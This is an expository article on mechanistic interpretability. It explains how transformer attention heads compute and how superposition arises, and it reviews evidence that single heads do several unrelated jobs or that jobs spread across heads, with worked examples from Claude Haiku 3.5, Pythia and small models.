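# Polysemantic attention heads and features distributed across several heads

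## What does an attention head compute, and why have heads been treated as units?

An attention head moves information between words in a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Attention layers, each with several heads working in parallel, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Only the heads carry information from one position to another, so explaining how a model uses its context largely means explaining what its heads do.

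Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside such networks. Researchers in the field have often described each head as having a single job, such as attending to the previous word or copying a name. That description fails if one head does several unrelated jobs, or if several heads share one job.

### Inside one head

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. At every position $i$, the model keeps a vector $x_i$ of length $d_{\text{model}}$. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, and much later work has adopted the paper's way of describing heads.

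A head has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, map the stream vector $x_i$ at each position to a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, each of a much shorter length $d_{\text{head}}$. The fourth, $W_O$, expands the result back to full length. In the base model of 2017, the two lengths were 512 and 64, with eight heads in each layer.

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score:

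$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The division keeps scores moderate. If the components of the query and key are independent with unit variance, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. A model that predicts the next token must not look ahead, so the head sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. A softmax then turns the remaining scores into weights:

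$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, so each position's weight depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth position with a score of 2 lowers the first weight to 0.40. The full table of weights $A$ is the head's attention pattern.

With these weights the head averages the values, and $W_O$ maps the average back into the stream:

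$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O r_i$$

Vaswani and colleagues described a layer's output differently. They joined the vectors $r_i$ from all heads end to end and multiplied the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result as a sum:

$$x_i^{\text{after}} = x_i + \sum_h W_O^h\, r_i^h$$

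The joined form runs faster on hardware. The sum makes plain that heads in the same layer work independently and simply add their outputs to the stream. (Both forms here leave out biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each layer reads it.)

### The QK and OV circuits

The query and key matrices only ever act together. Writing out the dot product gives $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, so the scores depend on the single product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. Values and outputs combine in the same way into $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, and the whole head becomes

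$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The first product is the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second is its OV circuit, which determines what information the head moves from an attended position and where in the residual stream it writes that information. The head is nonlinear only in how it computes its attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues proposed running a model once to save its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, this makes the logits (the model's scores for each possible next token) a linear function of the input tokens.

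Both products are $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ matrices, but their rank is at most $d_{\text{head}}$ because each passes information through only $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. With the 2017 sizes, a 512-by-512 OV matrix transmits at most 64 independent directions of the attended vector and discards the rest. Typical heads have 64 or 128 dimensions, between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's width, so two heads can easily write to separate parts of the stream. Elhage and colleagues report that when one head's bandwidth is too small, a second head sometimes has the same attention pattern to carry more information.

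Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, a single head is limited in the patterns it can represent. This is easiest to see in a one-layer model without MLPs, where multiplying out the circuits gives tables over tokens. These tables show the model's skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C". The QK circuit relates A to B and the OV circuit relates A to C, but nothing inside a single head relates B to C. If a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their small models.

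### Why researchers settled on heads

Because an attention layer's output is a sum over heads, researchers can describe each head's contribution separately. Each head also has its own softmax, which was the original reason for having several heads. Two heads can each put nearly all their weight on a different position, while a single head attending to both would have to average them. Researchers dispute whether these properties make the head a natural unit or only a convenient one.

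Heads also seemed easy to interpret. Vaswani and colleagues observed that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the visualisation work that followed, including a 2019 study in which Clark and colleagues found heads that link a verb to its direct object or a pronoun to its noun.

Two types of head recur throughout the literature. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token into the current position, where later layers can use it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that continues repeated sequences of random tokens. Given A B … A, it attends from the second A to B and raises the logit of B. It usually depends on a previous-token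 head in an earlier layer, which has recorded at B's position that A came before it.

However, an attention pattern alone is weak evidence of what a model uses. Kadem and Zheng cite Jain and Wallace, who produced drastically different attention patterns with identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith, who often found little change after removing the tokens with the most attention. Such results led researchers to move from observing heads towards intervening on them.

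Ablation removes a component's output and measures how much worse the model does. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, so that later layers receive something closer to their usual input. Ablating a head amounts to deleting one term from the sum, and covering every head takes one test per head. Michel and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that removing most of them made little difference. Those heads may still contribute, because if two heads compute the same thing, removing either one may change almost nothing, while removing both makes the model worse.

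For induction heads, the evidence from ablation is strong, at least in small models. Olsson and colleagues found that in small attention-only models, these heads produced nearly all in-context learning, meaning the improvement in prediction as the context grows. They had no ablations for their largest models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports a more specific test on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Blocking only the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads entirely. This readable pattern therefore accounted for most of what the heads contributed on the tasks tested.

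Patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on another input. For example, a researcher might record one head's output on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, the head carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Path patching sends the substitute only to selected later components. The method is still commonly used. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) used it to identify a few key heads, then named them from their attention patterns. An "answer decision head" concentrates its attention on the chosen option and attends less to the other candidates, and an "unknown head" attends strongly to the word "unknown" shortly before the final layers.

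Such experiments aim to find circuits, which *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2025) defines as the minimal computational subgraphs responsible for a model's behaviour on specific tasks. The nodes are usually heads and MLPs, and an edge means that one component reads what another writes. A previous-token head feeding an induction head is about the simplest example. (The terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" use the word more narrowly, for weights within one head.) Researchers commonly label each head in a published circuit with one role, based on its behaviour on the task under study.

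### Features, neurons and superposition

Researchers first worried that a network's visible parts might be the wrong units when studying neurons, the individual elements of an MLP layer. They want to describe a network in terms of features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) usually treats a feature as a direction in activation space. If feature $k$ has direction $d_k$ and strength $f_k$, the activation vector is the sum $\sum_k f_k d_k$. This definition is a working assumption, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that need more than one dimension.

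Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, when ideally each would respond to one feature. One neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as slightly overlapping directions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this with a tiny network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then recovers them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. If all five features are active most of the time, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If the features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent, the network stores more than two, and they interfere somewhat with one another.

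For example, two dimensions can represent five features as unit-length directions 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, reading along each direction gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two farther away. Subtracting 0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the rest. If the first and third features are both active at strength 1, they nearly cancel each other. After the same steps, both read zero, while the second feature, which is absent, reads 0.31. The scheme works only because such combinations are rare. If the two coordinates are two neurons, each responds to several features, so both are polysemantic.

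Polysemanticity can arise without superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In the simplest, a layer has no more features than neurons, but the feature directions happen not to line up with the neurons. For example, two features at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to two neurons, make both neurons polysemantic even though the features don't interfere with each other.

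A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering the features. It is a small separate model, trained to rewrite an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the total size of the entries of $f$. The penalty drives most of them to zero. L0, the average number of entries active at once, measures how sparse the description is. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features in this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben and colleagues, 2024) used such features to locate the causes of a model's answer more finely than earlier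 decompositions had. It studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary".

A head can also be described in terms of features. The attention score is bilinear in the stream vectors at the query and key positions, so writing each vector as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature. Each pair has its own weight, $d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_b$. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the induction head this way. The head's QK circuit matches "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X", and its OV circuit turns "this token is Y" into "say Y".

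*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a looser version of induction in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The largest term in the attention score pairs a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as it would in an ordinary induction head.

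Heads are harder to decompose than neurons. A neuron writes along one fixed direction, but a head can write along as many as $d_{\text{head}}$ directions, and its attention score depends on two positions. The better unit for attention layers would be an attentional feature, which combines one rule for where to attend with one rule for what to move, but Luger and colleagues do not yet know what such features look like in general. They study heads as a stand-in and expect them to be harder to interpret than attentional features.

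## What does it mean for a head to have several roles, or for a role to have several heads?

Whether a head has one role depends on how a role is defined. A role is usually defined as one attentional feature, which combines a rule for where to attend with a rule for what to move. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the term for a relationship between pairs of tokens. A model computes this relationship with some linear combination of the heads that attend between the tokens, so a feature may use one head or several. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, prefer the term "attention unit" because "feature" already means a direction in activation space.

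Heads would be the right parts to study if every head carried out exactly one attentional feature and every feature used exactly one head. A head is polysemantic if it carries out several unrelated features in different contexts, and a behaviour is distributed if several heads carry it out together. Attention superposition is a narrower term than either. It means that a layer has more attentional features than heads and stores them as overlapping combinations of heads.

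A layer with two heads and three features can have polysemantic heads, a distributed feature, and superposition. Suppose the first feature uses head 1, the second uses head 2, and the third uses both. Head 1 is polysemantic because it takes part in the first and third features, and the third feature is distributed across both heads. If head 1 writes the same thing for both of its features, a later layer needs head 2's output to distinguish them, and the two-head layer as a whole is in superposition.

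Each property can also occur without the others. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a learned feature that is active inside questions beginning with "Which". Three heads in the same layer each account for more than 10% of its variance, and together they move information forward from the word "Which". The behaviour is therefore distributed, but this does not show whether the heads lacked capacity. Luger and colleagues discuss a complex behaviour in which several heads together help determine where Claude Haiku 3.5 breaks lines. They do not count this as superposition, because each head is interpretable on its own.

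The definition of a polysemantic head requires its roles to be "unrelated", which is a human judgement. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction responds when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. The researcher would probably call it polysemantic, although a physicist would see a single quantity. Similarly, a head that appears to have two jobs may have one that nobody has yet described well.

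### Several jobs without superposition

Luger and colleagues argue that a polysemantic head can't be treated as evidence of superposition by analogy with neurons, because a head's output has many dimensions and a neuron's has one.

If a neuron responds equally strongly to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, it adds the same vector to the residual stream in both cases. A later layer therefore needs other neurons to tell the cat from the car. Luger and colleagues say this is superposition by definition.

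A head can write along more than one direction, so it can keep its behaviours separate. Suppose that one behaviour writes along a direction $u_A$ and another along a perpendicular direction $u_B$. When the head performs the first behaviour at strength 1, a later component that reads along $u_A$ gets 1, and one that reads along $u_B$ gets 0. When the head performs the second, the readings swap. If the head splits its attention 70 to 30 between the two, the readings are 0.7 and 0.3, so each component still picks up only one behaviour. No other head is involved, so this head is polysemantic without being in superposition.

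The argument's claim about neurons is too strong as stated. If two features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, a later layer must combine the neurons to separate the features, but the features are not in superposition in the usual sense because there are only two of them in two dimensions. In January 2024, Anthropic also described two neurons that did not depend on other neurons, both in one-layer models trained to have very sparse activations.

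One of these neurons responded to three unrelated kinds of text, including "it's" and "many of". No other neuron fired to distinguish them, but the residual stream carried the current token, and the model's output combined this information with the neuron's activation. For the other neuron, the researchers removed the stream's direct contribution by replacing it with the MLP's output. The neuron then fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model predicted suitable continuations for each. A softmax can separate meanings by activation strength alone. For example, if the neuron's activation is $x$ and three possible outputs have logits $x$, $3x-3$ and $5x-8$, the first has the highest logit at $x=1$, the second at $x=2$ and the third at $x=3$.

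These exceptions weaken the contrast with neurons but not the claim about heads. They also show that asking which component carries the distinguishing information is a better test than counting how many things a component responds to.

If an MLP layer has more features than neurons, the features must overlap, since each neuron supplies only one dimension. An attention head supplies many dimensions, so a layer can have more features than heads without overlap. A layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, or 768 dimensions in all. Each head could in principle write dozens of one-dimensional outputs without interference. Features that copy arbitrary tokens need many dimensions, so far fewer of them would fit.

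Luger and colleagues distinguish head polysemanticity with superposition from head polysemanticity without it. They have not determined which applies to their clearest example, an early head in Haiku 3.5 that measures line width and also links the pieces of years and long words. The answer depends on whether later layers can recover the result of each job from this head's output alone or also need the output of other heads.

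### Where the jobs differ

Two jobs in one head can differ in where the head attends, in what it moves, or in both. Writing each circuit as a sum of simple terms makes the possibilities explicit:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k a_k b_k^T, \qquad W_{OV} = \sum_k u_k v_k^T$$

A term in the first sum raises the attention score when the query position contains feature $a_k$ and the key position contains $b_k$. A term in the second sum reads feature $v_k$ at the attended position and writes $u_k$. Each sum can have at most $d_{\text{head}}$ independent terms.

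A head's QK circuit can match many different pairs of query and key features while its OV circuit just copies content from the attended token. One such head in Haiku 3.5 helps select the answer in multiple-choice questions. In other contexts it uses different query and key features but still copies. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, because the matches share a template in which the key is something the model has marked as relevant and the query is a position about to produce it. One could object that a loose enough template will fit almost any set of rules, and Luger and colleagues concede that they lack a description precise enough to test.

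A head can follow one rule for where to attend but move several kinds of information. A previous-token head, for example, may move the earlier token's identity, its grammatical number and whether it begins a sentence. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that many learned features in an 18-layer transformer fell into groups whose members used nearly identical mixtures of heads, and so shared an attention pattern, but moved different information.

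Such a group might be several narrow features or a single wide one. The method allowed each learned feature only one output dimension, so a wide feature would always appear as a group. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, whereas two typical sizes would be expected if models had only narrow skip-trigrams and wide copying features. There may be no natural boundary between a head that does one broad thing and a head that does several narrow things in the same place.

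**Where the head attends and what it outputs vary together.** The line-width head, for example, attends from "776" back to "1" in the year 1776, and from one newline to an earlier newline. Its outputs in the two cases form separate clusters. This is the least ambiguous kind of polysemanticity, because the two cases share no common description in either attention or output.

However, the weights don't tie a particular attending rule to a particular output. The two are linked only through the features that the attended token contains. Suppose the first job should match $b_1$ and move $v_1$, and the second should match $b_2$ and move $v_2$. If a token contains $b_1$ and $v_2$, the head attends to it under the first rule but moves content that belongs to the second. The jobs stay separate only to the extent that $b_1$ occurs with $v_1$, and $b_2$ with $v_2$, in real text.

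The "keep … in bay" errors arise because the OV circuit cannot take the query into account. Anthropic calls skip-trigrams "OV-incoherent" if the same attended token should lead to different outputs for different queries. A model needs more than one head to get several of these skip-trigrams right, however large each head is.

### How two jobs interfere

Even when the outputs are separate, the two jobs share a softmax. Suppose a head has two query-key matches, and each query points along its own key and scores 10 on it. All keys have the same length. If the two keys are at right angles, each query scores 0 on the other key, and the matches don't interfere.

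Now let the keys overlap, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. The first query then scores 3 on the wrong key. If the right key is also in the context, this hardly matters, since $e^{3}$ is less than a thousandth of $e^{10}$. If the right key is absent, and the context contains eight other tokens that score 0, the wrong key receives

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 8} = \frac{20.1}{28.1} \approx 0.72$$

of the attention. The head then moves the wrong token's content at nearly three-quarters of full strength. The table gives the same calculation for other overlaps.

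| Cosine between the keys | Score on the wrong key | Its share, right key present | Its share, right key absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.11 |
| 0.125 | 1.25 | 0.0002 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.0009 | 0.72 |
| −0.5 | −5 | below 0.000001 | 0.0008 |

The share in the first row is 0.11, or one-ninth, because all nine remaining tokens score 0. Only relative scores matter, so a weak match that gets a small share beside a strong one can still get by far the largest share when no other token matches.

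Many heads reduce the problem by attending heavily to the first token when no other token matches well, a pattern known as an attention sink. If the first token scores 6 in the example, the wrong key's share of attention falls from 0.72 to 0.05, while the right key still gets 0.98 when it is present.

The overlap of 0.125 in the table is typical of random keys in a head with 64 dimensions. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, uses such keys to show how many matches one head can hold. Each item gets a key made of $d_{\text{head}}$ random +1s and −1s, and each query equals its target's key. Before scaling, the right key scores $d_{\text{head}}$, while wrong keys score around $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ in magnitude. With 64 dimensions, these scores are 64 and about 8. Because this gap widens as the head grows, the dimension needs to grow only with the logarithm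 of the number of items. A head can therefore hold many more matches than it has dimensions, if small errors are acceptable.

That construction assumes that the items do not overlap in the residual stream. In practice the stream is compressed, and Adler finds that interference then grows with the number of relations assigned to each head. For a fixed total key dimension, many small heads then store more relations than a few large ones, even if every query has only one target. A model can therefore benefit from spreading different matches over different heads. However, this result is for an idealised layer, and Adler's experiments use single layers trained on controlled tasks.

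### A third job in two dimensions

Overlapping keys don't have to interfere if the queries can adjust. In the example with a cosine of 0.3, the first query could tilt slightly away from the second key and become about 5% longer. It would then still score 10 on the first key but exactly 0 on the second. This works whenever the keys are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as keys.

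A head with two dimensions loses this option at its third behaviour, because a query in a plane can be perpendicular to one wrong key but not to two that lie along different lines. The most even arrangement puts the three keys 120 degrees apart. Each query then scores 10 on its own key and −5 on the other two, as in the last row of the table. Softmax gives these negative scores almost no weight, so the third behaviour barely affects the attention pattern. Interference becomes a bigger problem with five behaviours, when some wrong key must score above zero. Five evenly spaced keys have a cosine similarity of 0.31 with their neighbours, as the five features in the toy network did.

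The outputs interfere with one another earlier, because a two-dimensional head can write in only two independent directions, so three outputs have to overlap as well. Suppose they too are 120 degrees apart. When the head performs the first behaviour at full strength, a component reading for the first gets 1, and those reading for the second and third get −0.5. A later MLP can discard negative readings with its ReLU, but they would lower the second and third behaviours' logits if the output fed directly into the prediction. If the head divides its attention equally among the three tokens, the outputs sum to zero.

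This head has three features in two dimensions, so it is in superposition even without other heads. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* calls this "bottleneck superposition", to distinguish it from superposition across heads. The post describes a small trained model whose two heads usually each attended fully to one important token. The heads sometimes divided their attention over the same tokens, which was much harder to interpret, but only when each head had fewer than three dimensions. Real heads are much wider, so they can hold more features before this kind of superposition occurs, but a few behaviours that copy arbitrary tokens could fill them.

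### Two jobs at the same moment

Doing two jobs for the same query is much harder for a head than doing them in different contexts, because one attention pattern has to serve both. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) proves this for a head that reads a list of $n$ whole numbers between 1 and $M$. From the head's output, one linear classifier must identify the smallest number and another must identify the largest.

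Either task alone is easy. To find the minimum, the head can give smaller numbers much larger weights, so that the smallest number present dominates the average. These are the wrong weights for finding the maximum. The numbers' weights might instead follow some complicated order, but a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres says that any long sequence contains a fairly long stretch, not necessarily of neighbours, that only rises or only falls. Whatever the weights, there is a large group of numbers whose order is bad for one of the tasks. The value vectors of that group must then be distinct enough for a lightly weighted number to show through, which takes either many dimensions or high precision. Hsu and Xu obtain the bound

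$$d\,(1 + p + \log_2 \ell) \;\ge\; \min\left\{\left\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2} \right\rfloor\right\}$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the value vectors, $p$ is the number of binary places in their entries and $\ell$ is their maximum length. The bracket on the left is roughly the number of bits per entry.

For lists of 20,000 numbers between 1 and 100 million, the right-hand side is about 10,000, so one head with 16 bits per entry would need at least 625 dimensions. Two heads with whole-number entries, one for each task, need only 148 dimensions each.

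The theorem assumes that answers must be exact on every possible list and that only linear classifiers follow the head. A single head followed by a large enough neural network could do both tasks. The theorem therefore does not rule out polysemantic heads in language models, but it suggests that their roles will rarely compete for the same query. The line-width head fits this pattern, because a token is almost never both a newline and the end of a year.

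### The dispute over "superposition"

Researchers use "attention superposition" for several of these situations, which makes their findings hard to compare. The strictest definition is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire. They reserve the term for a layer that spreads computations across a smaller number of heads. They find computations spread across several heads in a small language model, but they don't call this alone superposition.

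Some researchers apply the term "superposition" to attention heads. Jermyn et al. use it for features "spread across heads". He et al. use it both for a unit spread over several heads and for several units in one head, so their term covers every polysemantic head. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, reports that many heads seem to do the same thing on part of the data and treats this as some evidence of superposition. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) tentatively applies the word to heads that have the same attention patterns on average but different ones on individual sequences. Redundancy or an ordinary division of labour could explain either observation.

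*Beyond Components* (2025) departs furthest from the strict sense of "superposition", modelling each head as a superposition of "orthogonal subfunctions". Orthogonal parts do not interfere with each other, so in Luger and colleagues' terms this is polysemanticity without superposition. Its claim that one head can contain several separable functions is compatible with theirs, and the two differ only in how they use "superposition".

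Even the strict definition depends on what one counts. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trains an attention layer on several regression tasks at once. If there are two heads per task, each task gets its own pair. If there are fewer, some heads must serve more than one task, which the paper calls superposition. In its example with two tasks and three heads, all three heads contribute to both tasks. Counting tasks would rule out superposition here, because there are fewer tasks than heads. But each task would normally use two heads, so the two tasks would need four heads to avoid sharing.

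The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion. Jermyn and colleagues report significant evidence of attention superposition in a real language model, while Luger and colleagues, a group that includes Jermyn, write in 2026 that they have no confirmed example in one. Both statements can be true because the later paper uses a stricter definition. Besides being spread across heads, the behaviour must be hard to interpret in any single head but become clear when several are viewed together.

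Any definition that compares features with heads also requires knowing what the features are. A reader commenting on the OV-coherent toy model objects that a model that seems to pack in too many circuits may just be running an algorithm its observers haven't thought of. Anthropic's researchers had already met this problem with their first example. After working out how a two-head version solved the task, they wrote in *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) that they no longer felt certain "attention head superposition" was the best description.

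## Which heads have been shown to do unrelated jobs?

The evidence for polysemantic heads is strongest in three cases: a head in a small attention-only model, a head in Pythia that mainly counts upwards, and an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5. In each case, researchers examined the head on ordinary text rather than relying on a single task. Ordinary text can also provide evidence that a head has only one job. Another Haiku head, which seemed to be for multiple-choice questions, probably has a single, much more general job.

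### A head that switches between attention patterns

Head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) of a four-layer model without MLPs stood out in an earlier study of how the model completes documentation in Python code, because it attended to recent tokens in one part of the prompt and acted as an induction head in another. In 2023, researchers tested the head on 5,000 prompts of web text and code from the model's training data and collected about 5 million rows of attention weights, one for each position the head attended from. They defined a few simple patterns and classified a row only if one of them accounted for at least 95% of it.

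The head most often attended to the last few tokens. The next most common pattern was inactivity, with attention on the markers for the start and end of a text. Rows that matched no definition came third, and another class mixed attention to recent tokens with induction. For two tokens that start a new line of code, one with three spaces of indentation and one with seven, about 87% of rows matched no definition. The researchers believe that most of these rows show one further pattern, in which the head attends to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

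They tested three of the patterns on prompts built to elicit each one. At a single position, they made the head attend only to the start marker, then checked whether the model still ranked the expected next token first.

| Pattern | Prompts | Expected token ranked first: intact, then blocked | Its mean probability: intact, then blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
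| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Recent tokens | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Blocking the head at other positions in these prompts barely changed the prediction. The head therefore matters in all three situations, specifically at the position where the pattern occurs. Other components can partly make up for its absence, since the model still ranked the right token first in 80% of the "recent tokens" prompts with it blocked. The prompts all imitated code, so the test doesn't show how much the head contributes to other text.

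The researchers suggested that the model reuses the head to save parameters, but they could not work out how its weights produce the different patterns. The current token does not determine the pattern, because both induction and the indentation pattern can start from the same kind of newline token. The mixed rows are even harder to explain, because sharing a head should be most difficult when it has to divide a single softmax between two patterns for the same query.

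### Heads that count upwards

A successor head takes an item from an ordered list and raises the logit of the next one, such as 3 after 2 or Thursday after Wednesday. In 2023, Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. On natural text, one successor head in Pythia also helped to form acronyms, copied earlier tokens, and made "greater-than" predictions, such as that a war that began in 1732 ended in a later year.

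Anthropic replicated the main finding in 2024 in an 18-layer model, starting from the weights. For each head, the researchers passed vectors for numbers, letters, days and months through the OV circuit and checked which list item scored highest in the output. The top-scoring item was the correct successor for about 80% of the items in the best head and about 60% in the second-best.

Two of the Pythia head's jobs may be closely related. Given "1", Anthropic's best head promotes "2" most, but also promotes "two", "second", "February", "3" and "4". It almost always suppresses earlier items in the same list. A head with an OV circuit like this would help predict larger numbers without a separate greater-than mechanism. Acronyms are much harder to explain as a kind of counting, so they are better evidence that the Pythia head is polysemantic.

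Anthropic also applied independent component analysis, which here rewrites each head's table of inputs and outputs as a weighted sum of patterns that recur across heads. One pattern was succession, another was copying, and a few favoured a whole category, such as numbers. Both of the top successor heads combined succession with category membership. The two patterns may serve a single job, because a head that predicts Thursday after Wednesday has to move forward in the list and stay within the days of the week.

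An ablation confirmed that the model uses these heads. On sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", the three highest-scoring heads ranked first, third and fifth among all heads by the damage their removal caused. However, a test on ordered lists cannot reveal a job such as forming acronyms. Anthropic left open whether the heads also help with numbered lists, years, or days of the week in ordinary prose.

### Three jobs in an early head

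The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is the clearest case so far. Researchers first knew it as a head that helps the model decide where to break lines. From each newline, it attends to a previous newline and computes the width of the current line, with help from character-counting heads in the previous layer.

When Luger and colleagues looked at the head on general text, they found two more behaviours, both caused by the way the tokenizer splits text. The tokenizer cuts the years 1000 to 1999 into a "1" and a three-digit number, and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also cuts long words such as "interpretability" into pieces, and the head often attends from "ability" back to "interpret". These three behaviours covered most of the examples they saw.

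The head may process tokens similarly even if they look different to a reader, so Luger and colleagues also examined its internal vectors. They selected the pairs of positions for which the head's output was largest and collected the query, key and output vectors for each pair. To each of these three sets they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the years, split words and newlines formed separate clusters. They had sorted the pairs into these groups using simple rules about tokens, not PCA, so the agreement between the groups and the clusters is not circular.

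When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Their analysis of individual examples had suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999, because the attention score came mainly from a query feature for the three-digit piece and a key feature for the "1". Neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed the cutoff, and Luger and colleagues do not explain it. The evidence that the head has a separate job for years is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular description of that job.

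### Why clusters are only a hint

Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a way to generate hypotheses, because clusters can appear even when a head does only one job. Attention depends on the dot product of query and key, and two very different queries can have the same dot product with each key. Suppose one group of queries lies near $(5, 1)$ and another near $(-5, 1)$, while the keys in the context are $(0, 4)$ and $(0, 2)$. A plot of the queries shows two distant clusters, but both groups score about 4 on the first key and about 2 on the second, so the head attends in nearly the same way for each.

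Clusters in a head's output are also weak evidence on their own, because the output depends on the content of the attended token. A head that copies whatever it attends to will produce one cluster for digits and another for names, even if copying is its only job. The line-width head is more convincing because its queries, keys and outputs all form separate clusters, and the clusters match behaviours that are easy to see in the text.

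PCA can also miss jobs. It shows only the directions with the most variance, and two behaviours might differ along a direction with little variance or separate only in more dimensions than the plot has. Since Luger and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest outputs, a behaviour that always produces small outputs would not appear.

### One job that looks like several

The answer-selection head has no clusters. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied heads of this kind in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, using questions such as "In what year did World War II end?" with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. From the last position, these heads attended to the option on which a "correct answer" feature was active and copied its letter. The researchers could change the model's answer by weakening that feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

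Their results already suggested a broader role, because part of the attention score came from a constant term in the query that made the heads favour correct answers at all times. The multiple-choice format only strengthened this effect. Kamath and colleagues also warned that their labels described a head's role on the prompt under study, and that they did not expect this to be its only role on other text.

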